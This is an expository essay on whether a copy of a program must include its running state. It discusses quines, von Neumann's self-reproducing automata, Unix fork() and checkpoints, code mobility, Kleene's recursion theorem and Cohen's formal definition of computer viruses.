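# Whether Copying Part of a Program's State Counts as Self-Reproduction

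## Program text, running state and the machinery that runs them

A thing reproduces itself when it makes a copy of itself, as living cells do. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to design machines that could build other machines like themselves, and people have since found many artificial examples, from computer viruses to small puzzle programs whose only output is their own text. The phrase "copies itself" is ambiguous for a running program, because the program has several parts and a copy may contain only some of them.

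Suppose a program adds one to a number and shows the result each time its user presses Enter. If the user types "text" first, the program prints its own text, the written instructions from which the computer runs it. The user has pressed Enter seven times, so the number is now 7.

The user can now get a second counter in two ways. The first is to ask for the program text, save the printout in a file and run that file. This produces a text copy, which is made from the program text alone, so it starts at 0 and shows 1 after the next press of Enter. The second is to have the operating system duplicate the running program, including its memory. This produces a snapshot copy, which continues from 7 and shows 8 after the next press.

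Whether the text copy or the snapshot copy counts as a copy of the program depends on what "the program" covers. The text copy matches the original character for character but has lost the count. The snapshot copy has kept the count, which was never part of what the programmer wrote.

### Four layers

Textbooks on operating systems distinguish a program from its running. Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), in *The Abstraction*, describe the program as a "lifeless thing" that sits on the disk, and call the running program a "process". A process has memory, and it has registers, which are small stores inside the processor. One register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. Another keeps track of the stack, where a running program puts its local variables and the addresses it must return to. To start a program, the operating system loads the instructions into memory,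 sets up a fresh stack and jumps to the program's entry point. A text copy goes through these same steps, so it begins at 0.

Green Tea Press' *Processes*, a chapter of another textbook, points out that two processes running the same program share the text but generally differ in their data and hardware state. For example, two windows could run the same counter program, with one showing 7 and the other 3.

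A program's text and state do nothing without a computer to run them, and the computer needs surroundings of its own. A copy may include or leave out any of these four layers.

| Layer | What it is | In the counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | The written instructions, as they stand before anyone starts the program | The lines in the file |
| Running state | Everything that changes during the run: memory, registers, call stack, place in the instructions | The 7, and the program's place in its loop |
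| Machinery | Whatever reads the instructions and acts on them | The Python interpreter and the processor |
| Environment | Everything else outside the program that the copying relies on, including the rules by which its world changes | The operating system, the disk, the power supply, the laws of physics |

The borders between program text, running state and machinery are not always clear. The Linux call fork() makes a snapshot copy of a running process, and its manual page, *fork(2)*, describes the child process as an "exact duplicate" of the parent and then lists the exceptions. Both memories have the same content at the moment of copying, but the child gets its own process number, its record of processor time resets to zero, and it does not inherit the parent's timers, memory locks or pending signals. Parent and child also share their position in any file that was already open, so if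 one of them reads ten lines, the other continues after those ten. That position changes during the run, as running state does, but the operating system keeps it outside the memory of either process.

The interpreter is another case that is hard to classify, because it is both the machinery that reads the counter's text and a program itself. While it runs, it is in the same memory as the count, so a fork() of the counter duplicates the interpreter as well, but not the processor.

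The environment can do all of the work, leaving nothing for the supposed replicator to do. The computer scientist Christopher Langton gives an example in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (1984). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells change together by one fixed rule, under which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. In Langton's example, each cell is "on" (1) or "off" (0), and its next state is the sum, modulo two, of its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours. A single "on" cell soon gives rise to five isolated "on" cells. Langton denies that the first cell reproduced itself, because the rule did all of the copying and a lone cell has no inner workings with which to contribute.

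### A program that prints its own text

The counter could print its own text by opening the file that contains it and printing the contents, but programmers regard that as cheating. A quine, named after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, is a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file.

A program can't print its own source code just by quoting it in a print command. *Quines*, by Ben Lynn, starts with a single print command containing quoted text. The command prints the text but not the word "print" or the quotation marks. Wrapping that program in a second print command only prints the first program, and however many layers the programmer adds, the output is always one layer short.

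This Python program gets round the difficulty in two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

It runs as follows.

1. Python carries out line one and stores a string under the name `s`. Inside quotation marks `\n` stands for a line break, so the stored string has two lines. They are `s = %r` and `print(s %% s)`.
2. Line two begins by working out `s % s`. After a string, the `%` sign tells Python to treat that string as a template and to fill its gap with whatever stands on the right. Here the same string stands on both sides.
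3. Python goes through the template. The characters `s = ` have no special meaning and pass straight into the result.
4. Next comes `%r`, the gap. Python's *String Formatting Operations*, part of the language's documentation, explains that `%r` inserts a value as the function repr() renders it. For a string, that is the form in which a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and the line break turned back into `\n`. The result now holds the whole first line of the program.
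5. The template's own line break starts a second line. After it come `print(s `, then `%%`, which Python's template rules turn into a single `%`, and then ` s)`. That completes the second line.
6. The print command puts the result on the screen, and it is the program.

The program uses one string twice. On the left of the `%` sign, Python interprets the `%r` and `%%` in the string as formatting instructions. On the right, the string is data, and the same `%r` and `%%` are copied as plain characters. Lynn compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it, which Quine insisted on in his logic teaching. "Boston is populous" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Boston' has two syllables" mentions the name itself.

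The counting program can work in the same way, with a longer string:

```
s = 's = %r\nn = 0\nwhile True:\n    if input() == "text":\n        print(s %% s)\n    else:\n        n = n + 1\n        print(n)'
n = 0
while True:
    if input() == "text":
        print(s % s)
    else:
        n = n + 1
        print(n)
```

This program is not strictly a quine, because a quine takes no input, but it prints its text in the same way. If the user asks for the text when `n` has reached 7, the second line of the printout is still `n = 0`, because the string being printed was set before the counting began and the loop doesn't change it.

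A programmer could instead put the count in the program's text. Lynn gives a quine-like program that carries a serial number in its text and prints a version of itself with the number raised by one. The counter needs only two small changes to do something similar: `n = 0` in the string becomes `n = %d`, and the second `s` in the print command becomes `(s, n)`, in both the string and the loop. When the count is 7, the printout contains the line `n = 7`. If that printout is run, it starts from its first line but shows 8 at the next press. Its text differs from the text the original started from. So the boundary between text and state is partly the programmer's choice, and a count can be passed on in either.

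### Von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann faced the same regress with machines instead of text. In lectures from 1949, published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he imagined a machine floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as rigid girders, muscle-like pieces that contract, and organs that join or cut. He stressed that the choice of parts matters greatly. Parts as complicated as whole organisms would define the problem away, while using single atoms would mean getting stuck on physics that has little to do with how organisms reproduce.

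Von Neumann first considered a machine tool that could inspect any object, list its parts and connections, and build another. One could give such a tool a copy of itself to duplicate. But a machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the tool has already listed. He preferred to start from a written description, encoded as a chain of girders in which an attached side piece stands for one and its absence for zero. A chain is easy to copy because it runs in only one direction.

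Let X be any machine and d_X its description. The scheme has three components:

- A, the constructor, reads d_X and builds X from the loose parts.
- B, the copier, takes d_X and makes another d_X.
- C, the controller, sets A and B to work in turn, fastens a copy of d_X to the new X and cuts the pair loose.

Hiroki Sayama (2007), in *On Self-Replication and the Halting Problem*, writes these steps as equations. With d_X for the description they read:

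```
A + d_X              →  A + d_X + X
B + d_X              →  B + d_X + d_X
(A + B + C) + d_X    →  {(A + B + C) + d_X} + {X + d_X}
```

Now call the whole assembly D, so that D = A + B + C. The last equation holds for any X that A can build, and D is such a machine. Putting D in the place of X gives

```
D + d_D  →  {D + d_D} + {D + d_D}
```

One machine with its description has become two, each with a description of its own.

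Von Neumann's 1949 scheme handled descriptions slightly differently. B turns one description into two, and A uses up one of them as it builds. The new machine gets the other, leaving the parent with none. His editor, Arthur Burks, noted that if B made three copies instead, the parent would keep one and could reproduce again.

Von Neumann thought the argument was not circular, even though D has to work from a description of D. He defined A, B and C by what they do with an arbitrary X, and only then substituted D for X, which requires no change to those definitions.

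Von Neumann did not count the constructor A as self-reproducing. Given its own description, d_A, it builds a second A but does not copy d_A, so the new constructor has no description to read and cannot build a third. Given d_B, the copier B makes more copies of that description but never builds another copier. The controller can only switch the others on, join things together and separate them. Only the combination reproduces itself, and von Neumann drew the general conclusion that a self-reproducing system can consist of parts that do not individually reproduce themselves.

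The description d_D has the same two jobs as the string in the quine. A interprets it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the step that avoids an infinite regress, in which the description would have to contain a description of itself. Lynn repeats a comparison from *Scientific American*, in which an architect wants to duplicate her studio, including the blueprint. If the blueprint includes a photocopier, the builders can build the new studio, use the photocopier to copy the blueprint and leave the copy on the desk, so the blueprint doesn't have to contain a drawing of itself. Langton notes that living cells also use their genetic information in both ways, and that von Neumann had arrived at the requirement without knowing how cells do it.

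The double use of the description also affects inheritance. If the description covers D and another machine, F, each generation builds an F as a by-product. If a random change turns the passage about F into a passage about F′, the constructor will build F′ and the copier will copy the altered passage, so all later generations will make F′. According to von Neumann, a random change in the passage about A, B or C will leave the next generation sterile.

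Lynn matches the quine to this scheme piece by piece. Printing a string corresponds to the constructor, and putting quotation marks around it corresponds to the copier. The match is good, with one large gap. D's offspring includes a new constructor, copier and controller, whereas the quine outputs two lines of text. The interpreter that did the reading and quoting existed beforehand and is not in the output. D also depends on things that existed beforehand, since somebody must supply the container and the parts, but it depends on less.

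### Four answers

Some people hold that a copy must include the running state, so of the two counters they accept only the one that continues from 7. Others hold that the program text is enough, so they also accept the counter that restarts from 0 as a full copy. They can cite the recursion theorem, a mathematical result about programs that work with their own text. A third view requires new machinery along with the text, as in von Neumann's scheme. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) start from that scheme in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, where they look for formal tests of real self-reproduction. The last view requires only that a successor carry on the functions or goals of the original, so a counter that somebody rewrote from scratch in another language would qualify.

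## The view that a copy must include the running state

People who hold that a copy must include the running state think a copy of a running program has to do what the original would have done next. They generalise from cases such as a counter that has reached 7. A copy of the program's text restarts from 0, while a copy that includes the running state continues from 7, and anyone who relies on the count will prefer the second. The difference matters more when the program has more work in memory. If a simulation has run for three weeks, a text copy has to repeat those three weeks to catch up.

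### The same behaviour from now on

Write s_t for the running state at step t, x_t for the input at that step and y_t for the output. The program text, together with the machinery that reads it, fixes two rules, F and G:

```
s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t)      the next state
y_t     = G(s_t, x_t)      the output
```

In the counter, one step is one line that the user enters. The program always waits for a line at the same place in its loop, so the only state that matters is the number n. If the user presses Enter, F gives n + 1 and G shows n + 1. If the user types "text", F leaves n unchanged and G prints the text.

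Suppose somebody makes a snapshot copy at step T. Its state is s_T, the same as the original's. If both programs get the same input x_T, then F takes both to the same s_{T+1} and G gives both the same output. The same holds at every later step, so the copy will behave exactly as the original would from T onwards, for any sequence of inputs. This is the snapshot criterion. A program that reads the clock or gets random numbers from the operating system meets it only if those values count as inputs.

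A text copy starts in the initial state, s_0, so it is guaranteed only to repeat the original's behaviour from the start, given the same inputs. After seven presses of Enter, it reaches 7, as the original did. A text copy is in effect a snapshot copy of the original made at the moment it started.

The criterion doesn't require a bit-for-bit duplicate. Memory usually contains data that the program will never read again, such as the last line typed into the counter, and a copy without that data still passes. Some programs carry nothing over from one input to the next. A program that doubles whatever number the user types, for example, responds the same way at every step, so a copy of its text alone also passes, and the dispute about running state has no practical consequences for that program.

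### Does a quine leave anything out?

Readers of LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, argued about this under a 23 December 2013 post by Rob Bensinger on how an artificial agent could connect its own experiences with the hardware it runs on. In a footnote, Bensinger wrote that an agent cannot represent itself completely, because the representation would have to contain itself. One commenter called this obviously false, saying that an agent can include an exact description of itself by quining.

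Another commenter replied that a quine prints only the source code and leaves out the registers, the contents of main memory and the voltages in the hardware. A commenter called shminux answered that this objection would rule out any self-description, because there is always a lower level to ask about, down to quarks and leptons. A description has to stop at some level, and shminux saw little benefit in going below one that people already understand well.

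A defender of the view that a copy must include registers and memory replied with the example of a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. If a network fails to tell certain things apart, the code that defines its artificial neurons and learning rule probably won't explain why. One also has to examine the network that the rule produced, which is in memory.

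Two neural networks can share every line of code and still behave differently. If one has learned from photographs of animals and the other from handwritten letters, no one can tell from the code which is which. Copying only the code produces an untrained network.

Another commenter thought that a program could recover its state from its text by simulating itself from the start up to the present. When asked whether this would also require a full record of the environment, the commenter admitted to having assumed a program without input. In the notation above, the text gives F, G and s_0, and the state s_T follows once the inputs x_0 to x_{T−1} are known. The text plus a complete log of the inputs therefore contains as much information as the snapshot, but recovering the state requires rerunning the whole computation. The counter's log is seven presses of Enter, while a trained network's would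 include all the training data, in the right order, and every random number used.

That leaves shminux's question of where to stop. A natural answer is that the right level depends on what one wants to explain. Three questions about the counter test this:

- Why does the number rise by one at each press? The program text explains that.
- Why did it show 8 just now? The explanation needs the text and the count.
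- Why did it show 9 when it should have shown 8? If a faulty memory chip flipped a bit, the explanation is in the hardware.

The answer is sound, and it also explains why the requirement need not extend down to quarks. As long as the hardware works properly, voltages affect the program only through the bits they represent, and the rule F refers to those bits. Two computers with slightly different voltages but the same bits will continue in the same way, so someone who requires a copy to include the registers and memory need not also require the voltages.

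One difficulty is that "the running state" depends on whether the program is described by the rules of its programming language or those of the processor. For a Python counter that adds one at each press, the state in Python's terms might be `n = 7` and a place in the loop, and the program could continue from there on any computer with a Python interpreter. In the processor's terms, the state is a long list of bytes and register values, including the interpreter's internal records, and only a compatible processor can use it. A copy resumed from either snapshot will show 8 at the next press. If response time also counts as behaviour, both snapshots may be incomplete, because speed depends partly on the contents of the processor's caches (small, fast stores for recently used data).

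Explaining a program also takes more than copying it. An operating system can duplicate a trained network's weights without anybody understanding them. The commenters wanted to know what an agent can find out about itself.

### What fork() copies and what it changes

The Unix call fork() is the closest common operation to a full copy of a running program. Suppose a programmer adds this call to the counter program, and the program reaches it when the count is 7.

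1. The counter calls fork().
2. The operating system creates a second process, the child, with the same memory contents and the same place in the instructions.
3. The call returns in both processes. In the parent its result is the child's process number, and in the child it is 0. If the system could not create a child, the parent gets −1.
4. Each process checks the result and goes on accordingly.

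The exceptions already mentioned, such as the child's new process number and missing timers, come from POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems. This table compares the main exceptions listed on the standard's page, The Open Group's *fork*, with what the child does receive.

| Part of the parent | What the child gets |
|---|---|
| Memory, including variables and the calling thread's stack | The same contents, which each process can then change separately |
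| Place in the instructions | The same place |
| Result of the call | 0 instead of the child's process number |
| Process number | A new one |
| Open files | Its own references to the same open files, with a shared position in each |
| Pending signals (messages that the system has not yet delivered) | None |
| Alarms and timers | None running |
| Record of processor time used | Zero |
| Locks that the parent process holds on files | None |
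| Reads and writes still going on in the background | None |
| Other threads | None |

Parent and child have to differ somewhere if they are to do different jobs. If fork() returned the same result to both, they would have the same memory, the same place in the instructions and the same rule, so they would keep taking the same steps. The programmer could not have the child go on counting while the parent waited, unless the program got its process number from the operating system. That number is also a difference between the two, which the system keeps outside the program's memory. The snapshot criterion also implies that a difference is needed, since two equal states diverge only when they receive different inputs, and the result of fork() is the first such input.

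Many of the other changes correct records that would be false or harmful in the child. The child has used no processor time yet, so the parent's total would be false for it. If the child inherited an exclusive lock on a file, two processes would hold a lock meant for one. The Open Group treats the call as happening at a single instant, so a signal sent to a group of processes before that instant goes only to the parent, and one sent afterwards goes to both.

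Whether the child meets the snapshot criterion depends on the program. The counter never uses timers or signals, so its child shows 8 at the next press, as the parent would. But if a program sets an alarm to wake itself in ten seconds and then calls fork(), the parent wakes up and the child doesn't, because the system cancels the child's alarm.

Programs can add their own exceptions. On Linux, as *fork(2)* explains, a program can mark areas of its memory in advance so that the child gets them filled with zeros or doesn't get them at all. Linux also puts off most of the physical copying. At first it duplicates only the tables that record where the parent's memory is, and it copies a block of memory when either process writes to it. Right after the call, two counters are running, but they share most of their bytes in physical memory. This still meets the snapshot criterion, which is about what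 each process will do next.

### The missing threads

The last row of the table causes the most trouble. A process can have several threads, each with its own stack and its own place in the instructions. The child gets only the thread that called fork(), but it gets the memory that all of them were using.

Suppose thread A calls fork() while thread B is changing a shared list. B has set a lock in memory to keep other threads from touching the list. The child gets the half-changed list and the lock, which is still set, but it doesn't get a copy of B to finish the change and release the lock. If the child's only thread waits for that lock, it may wait forever. The standard therefore restricts such a child to a small set of safe operations until it loads a new program.

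Copying only part of a program's running state can be worse than copying none of it, because the parts refer to one another. A copy of the program's text alone would have started with a fresh list and an open lock. This is a point in favour of copying the whole state.

The standard's developers considered and rejected a call named forkall(), which would have duplicated every thread. The Open Group notes that forkall() would preserve the locks and let all the threads carry on, but would cause a problem with files, which are outside the process and so are not duplicated. If one of the parent's threads is reading from a file during the call, that thread and its copy will then share a position in the file, and each may take data that the other needed. The programmer would have to coordinate the threads before making the call.

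Many programs that call fork() use very little of the copied state. The child often calls exec almost immediately, which replaces its program with a different one. According to the POSIX standard's rationale, this is the only use left for fork() in multithreaded programs.

### Who does the copying?

Even if the child is a good enough copy, it's doubtful how much of the copying the program did itself. Mammel (1982), in *introspection vs. self-printing*, a message to a Usenet discussion group, pointed out that a compiled Unix program cannot read itself. It can copy itself with fork(), Mammel added, but "this is a special provision". In Mammel's opinion, the operating system is the only program really running on the computer, and the others depend on what it allows them to do.

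Mammel preferred another example, a file named "me" containing four commands for the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The commands copy "me" to a file called "you", delete "me", rename "you" to "me" and give everyone permission to run it. The shell goes back to the instructions it is carrying out and copies them to another place. Mammel treats the files as the machine's memory and everything in the computer's working memory as part of the processor.

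The copying command may be just as much a special provision as fork(), since both are part of the system. But the example does move the boundary between program and machine. If the shell counts as the machine, its place in the list of commands is part of the machine's state, and a copy of the file looks complete. Someone who insists on copying the running state will object that a new run of the file starts at the first command.

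Still, a process has to call fork() to be copied this way, and most processes never do, whereas the rule of Langton's world multiplies a single "on" cell whatever the cell does. But the process contributes only a single request, which the system would carry out for any other process. A replicator is anything that gets copied through its own influence on the copying, and by that definition the forking counter only just qualifies.

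### Moving a running program to another computer

In the 1990s many researchers wanted to send programs across networks to run on distant computers, and they had to decide how much of a program to send. Fuggetta, Picco and Vigna (1998), in *Understanding Code Mobility*, noted that some systems were said to move a program's state when they only let the programmer pack up some of its data before the code left. To clear this up, they divided a running program into three parts. The code segment is the program text. The data space is the set of references to files and other resources the program can use. The execution state contains the program's private variables, call stack and position in the instructions.

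A system has strong mobility if it can move both a program's code and its execution state. It suspends the program, sends it to another computer and resumes it from the point it had reached. With weak mobility, only the code travels, perhaps with some initial data, and the program starts from the beginning on arrival. Strong mobility also includes remote cloning, in which the original stays where it is and keeps running while a snapshot copy goes to another computer. Either the program or some other program can decide when this happens, but it makes sense to say that the program copied itself only if the program itself decides.

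Weak mobility is enough for the counter, because the program's text can include the count, as in the printout with the line `n = 7`. It is harder to copy a program that is partway through searching a folder and every folder nested inside it. Its call stack records which folders it still has to finish. If the stack isn't copied, the search has to start again, unless the programmer has kept the same list in ordinary variables, which can be copied as data.

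*Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) describes how people worked around Java's support for only weak mobility. Some modified the Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code, and so lost much of the benefit of Java's portability. Others wrote tools that automatically reworked a program so that it saved its execution state in ordinary variables and found its place again on arrival. Some of these tools were neat, but they made the programs much larger. A snapshot copy therefore needs the information held in the stacks and registers, but the system doesn't have to be able to copy them directly, because a text with the right data can carry that information.

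Strong mobility doesn't move everything a program uses either. Fuggetta and colleagues distinguish resources that can be moved, such as stock-market data, from those that probably can't, such as a printer. A huge database could be moved in principle, but its owner may prefer to leave it where it is. For each reference in the program's data space, the system has to drop the reference, connect it to a resource at the new location, or move the original resource too. A program that was printing a page when it moved may resume with its execution state intact but without access to the printer.

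### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a snapshot saved to disk that lets somebody restart the program later, for example after a crash. It has to contain roughly what a process takes with it when it moves to another computer. *What is migration?* lists the process's memory, its code, its execution state and its references to other processes, such as the connections over which they exchange data. *Heterogeneous Strong Computation Migration*, a survey of how to move computations between different kinds of computer, similarly lists data, code and execution state. A raw dump of registers and memory is not much use on a different kind of computer, so the checkpoint has to describe the state in terms that both machines can interpret.

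Unlike with fork(), things outside the program change between saving a checkpoint and restarting from it. The counter might also write each number to a log file. If someone saves a checkpoint at 7 and the program crashes after reaching 10, the restarted program correctly shows 8, but it adds that 8 to a log that already ends in 8, 9, 10. To prevent this, the checkpoint must include the file, or at least its length, so that the restart can cut off the later entries. This remedy isn't available if the counter was sending its numbers to someone else's computer.

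Many programs write their own checkpoints and save only the variables they will need, which depend on what the program will do next. Saving the weights of a trained neural network is enough to get the same answers from it later, provided that the code is still available. Continuing the training as if it had never been interrupted also requires saving the place in the training data, the state of the random number generator and any running averages that the learning rule maintains. Both files are checkpoints of the same program at the same moment, but they meet the snapshot criterion for different kinds of future input.

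Some programs save part of their state to get rid of the rest. *Quine* (Ke 2026) presents a system, not a quine in the sense used here, that runs AI agents as ordinary Unix processes. Each agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model for its next action and carries it out. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the process must store the whole conversation and send it with each request. A long task eventually reaches the limit on how much text the model can take in. The agent then writes a note of its progress to a file or to its environment variables, which are short named strings attached to the process, and uses exec to reload its own program with an empty memory.

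After exec, the agent's conversation is gone, but the operating system still treats the agent as the same process, with the same number, parent and assignment. The child of an ordinary fork() counts as a new process, even though it has the entire conversation in memory. By the snapshot criterion, the child is the better copy of the agent, and the process that comes out of exec is a text copy with some notes.

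## The view that the program text is enough

If the program text is enough, the agent that reloads itself through exec with an empty memory is still a full copy, with or without its notes. Most people talk about software this way. They would say that two offices using the same word processor have copies of one program, whatever documents they have open.

A theorem also supports this view. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that for anything a computer can do with a program's text, there is a program that does the same thing with its own text.

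### Kleene's second recursion theorem

Write φ_p(y) for the output of a program p on an input y. A function is computable if some program computes it. Since a program is a text, it can also be the input of another program, or of a function. The theorem states that for every computable function g with two inputs there is a program e such that, for every y,

```
φ_e(y) = g(e, y)
```

The left side of the equation runs e, and the right side gives e's text to g as input. If g runs forever on some input, so does e. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) explains that g treats its first input as code and its second as data, so programmers can always write a program in terms of its own source.

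The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem, which is also Kleene's and takes its name from his symbol for the function it provides. That function, S, is computable and builds an input into a program. If p takes two inputs, x and y, then S(p, x) is the text of a program that takes only y and does what p would have done with both:

```
φ_{S(p, x)}(y) = φ_p(x, y)
```

In Python, S only needs to add a line before the text. If p uses the name `x` without ever setting it, S(p, 7) is the line `x = 7` followed by p.

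The recursion theorem now takes three steps.

1. Given g, write a program d that takes two inputs, t and y, and computes g(S(t, t), y). This is possible because g and S are both computable.
2. Let e be S(d, d), which is d with its own text built in as the first input.
3. Work out what e does:

```
φ_e(y) = φ_{S(d, d)}(y) = φ_d(d, y) = g(S(d, d), y) = g(e, y)
```

Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short paper. Readers have often found the proof too short and too tricky. When students asked Kleene how he had come up with it, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property.

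A quine follows at once. Let g ignore y and return its first input, so that g(e, y) = e. The theorem then supplies a program e whose output is e. With the Python version of S, the program d has to print S(x, x), which takes one line, and putting d's own text in front of it gives

```
x = "print('x = ' + repr(x) + '\\n' + x)"
print('x = ' + repr(x) + '\n' + x)
```

The second line is d. The first line is the same text as data, with the quotation marks and the extra backslash that repr() adds.

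Other choices of g give programs that do more with their text than print it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) also lists a self-recognising program, which checks whether its input is its own text by using a g that compares its two inputs. The paper also uses the theorem to define functions such as the factorial in languages where a procedure has no built-in way to call itself. Here g(e, 0) is 1, and for larger y, g(e, y) is y times the output of e on y − 1. To compute 3 × 2 × 1, e runs its own text on 2, which in turn runs it on 1, and then on 0.

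Each of these runs is a text copy, and the program would not work if they were snapshot copies. The first run keeps its 3 in memory until the answer for 2 comes back. A snapshot copy of that run would also be working on 3, so it would get no nearer to the answer.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a closely related version of the theorem. For any computable function f that turns program texts into program texts, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns each text x into a program that prints x, then e prints its own text, so it is again a quine. This version follows from Kleene's by letting g(e, y) be the output of f(e) on y. The paper adds that, informally, such a program "knows" its own source code.

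### What the theorem leaves out

The knowledge in question covers only the program's text. In the equation, e stands for the same string of characters throughout the run, and g receives no other information about the program. Two counters that show 7 and 3 have identical texts, so a self-recognising routine inside one would accept the other's text as its own. A program can also print its variables, as the counter prints `n`, but it does this by reading them from memory, which doesn't require a theorem.

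Moschovakis's own example shows the omission clearly. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and the symbol being read, which symbol to write, whether and how to move the head, and which state to enter next. Moschovakis writes the table as a string of symbols and treats the machine and the string as the same thing. He then proves that for any alphabet of three or more symbols, there is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and outputs itself. The machine leaves its table on the tape, but the output does not include the state in which it stops or the final position of its head.

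A machine may leave scratch work on the tape after its answer, so Moschovakis's proof uses the standard fact that every machine has a "tidy" version that gives the same answer and leaves the rest of the tape blank. The recursion theorem supplies a machine that outputs the table of its own tidy version. Since the tidy version gives the same answer, it outputs its own table with nothing after it. People who want a copy to include the running state would want to keep the contents of memory, but this proof treats them as scratch work to be removed.

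In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates the theorem with a robot that has a transparent front. The robot stands before a mirror, sees its whole mechanism or program, and copies it onto a board, correcting for the reversal. Because the copy is on the board and not inside the robot, there is no infinite regress, as with the architect's blueprint. Case calls this complete low-level self-knowledge. He describes the equivalent for programs without a mirror as a "quiescent" self-model, meaning one that is not running, a description that fits a program text well. The model fully describes how the robot works, but it need not record what the robot was doing when it looked in the mirror.

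### Bratley and Millo's ground rules

Programmers who wrote self-reproducing programs for fun had to decide what would count. Bratley and Millo (1972), in *Self-Reproducing Programs*, did not attempt a formal definition but laid down three rules:

- The program must produce a copy of itself that is "in some sense exact".
- It may not read or write any data files, except perhaps the one that receives the copy.
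- It must not depend essentially on how the computer represents characters, numbers or other data internally, or make special assumptions about the compiler (the program that translates the text into machine instructions).

Bratley and Millo insisted that a copy should not lose a single bracket or quotation mark. Their program in the language SNOBOL punched a deck of cards identical to the deck that held its source. Exact copying was harder in ALGOL 60. With one proposed set of output commands, they could find no way to print a closing quotation mark on its own, so they wrote the program for another set, which could output single symbols. Yet even with this demand for exactness, none of the three rules requires a copy to include the program's memory or its place in the instructions.

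Their LISP program is less clear-cut because it gets its text from its running state. LISP keeps a function's definition in memory as a list, and the program fetches its own definition with a lookup command called GET. The rules allow this because they forbid only data files. The output is still a copy of the text.

Bratley and Millo also saw that the choice of language could make the task trivial. They invented a language in which every program reproduces itself by outputting its own characters. To keep the question interesting, they limited it to well-known, standardised languages. Anyone who looks only at the text faces the problem of how much of the copying a language's interpreter may do.

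People wrote academic theses on self-reproducing programs before computer viruses became widely known. Jürgen Kraus wrote one in German at the University of Dortmund. The hacker group THC (2011) dates it to February 1980, about four years before Fred Cohen's early research on viruses.

### Cohen's viral sets

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) informally defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a "possibly evolved" copy of itself. It also gives a formal definition, in which a virus is a string of symbols on a Turing machine's tape. *Modeling Computer Viruses* (Van Zelst, 2008) restates the formal definition and examines it closely.

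The definition applies to a set of strings, V, and a particular machine, M. Suppose the head of M arrives at the first symbol of a string v from V, and M is in the same state as when it was first started. V is a viral set for M if, whenever this happens, two conditions hold at some later moment:

- A string v′ from V is on the tape, in cells that do not overlap with those of v.
- M wrote at least one symbol of v′ after reaching v.

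If V has only one member, v′ has to be an exact copy of v. A larger set allows variants, which is how the formal definition covers evolved copies.

The definition uses the machine's internal state only as a starting condition. M must be back in its initial state when it reaches the virus, much as an operating system starts a program at its entry point. When the copy is complete, M may be in any state, with its head anywhere on the tape. The copy therefore receives nothing from the machine's internal state, and the process starts again when M, back in its initial state, reaches the copy.

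But the string can contain data as well as instructions. A virus might carry a generation number, like the serial number in Lynn's quine-like program, and the set of all numbered versions could be a viral set. Cohen's definition does not distinguish the part of the string that acts as program from the part that acts as memory.

Van Zelst found that, under Cohen's definition, two machines that compute the same function can have different viruses. In the example, both machines add a 1 at the end of whatever is on the tape. The first writes the 1 directly, while the second writes a 0 in the blank cell and then changes it to a 1. The string "0" is a viral set on its own for the second machine, but not for the first, because after the second machine reads a 0 in its initial state, it briefly puts another 0 on the tape. Since the copy doesn't have to survive, one can't tell from the final tape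 whether any copying took place. Cohen's definition requires only the text to be copied, but applying it means examining the whole run.

### Writing the running state into the text

The two views differ less than they seem to, because a programmer can turn a running program's state into text. The function S from the proof of the recursion theorem also does this.

The loop of the counter uses the name `n` but does not give it a first value. Building in the value 0 gives the original program. Building in 7 gives this one, shown without the lines that print the text:

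```
n = 7
while True:
    input()
    n = n + 1
    print(n)
```

In the snapshot criterion's notation, this new text specifies the same rules F and G as the old one but starts from s_7 instead of s_0, so a copy made from it alone meets the criterion.

The counter is an easy case, since its state is a single number and it always waits at the same place in its loop. Treating every program this way requires a notation for any running state and a program that can resume from it. Alan Turing provided both for his own machines in 1936, when he designed a universal machine that can imitate any other given its table. Marion points out that such a machine executes a program by reading it as data. Turing's universal machine also keeps the imitated machine's running state as data, on the same tape as the program.

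Van Zelst gives an example in Turing's notation. DA stands for state 1, DAA for state 2, D alone for a blank cell and DC for the symbol 0. The table contains the rule DADDCRDAA, which splits into DA, D, DC, R and DAA. It means that a machine in state 1 reading a blank writes 0, moves right and goes into state 2. The imitated machine begins as DAD, which is state 1 in front of a blank. Applying the rule once gives DCDAAD, which is a 0 followed by state 2 in front of a blank. The code for the state comes just before the cell that the head is reading, so it also marks the head's position. The six letters DCDAAD are therefore the machine's entire running state, written in the same alphabet as its rules.

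Let u be a program with three inputs: the text of a program p, a written record c of p's running state, and any input still to come. u reads c and continues running p from that state. Building p and c into u gives a new program text that starts from state c when run. This works for the counter and also for a program halfway through a search of nested folders, whose state includes a long call stack. The tools that rewrote Java programs so they could resume on another computer did something similar with less general methods.

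So every other program allows the same choice between text and state that the counter's programmer had. But somebody first has to record c, and the s-m-n theorem doesn't provide a way to do it. The new text can also be long. If the state contains a million random digits, the new text has to contain them too, in some form.

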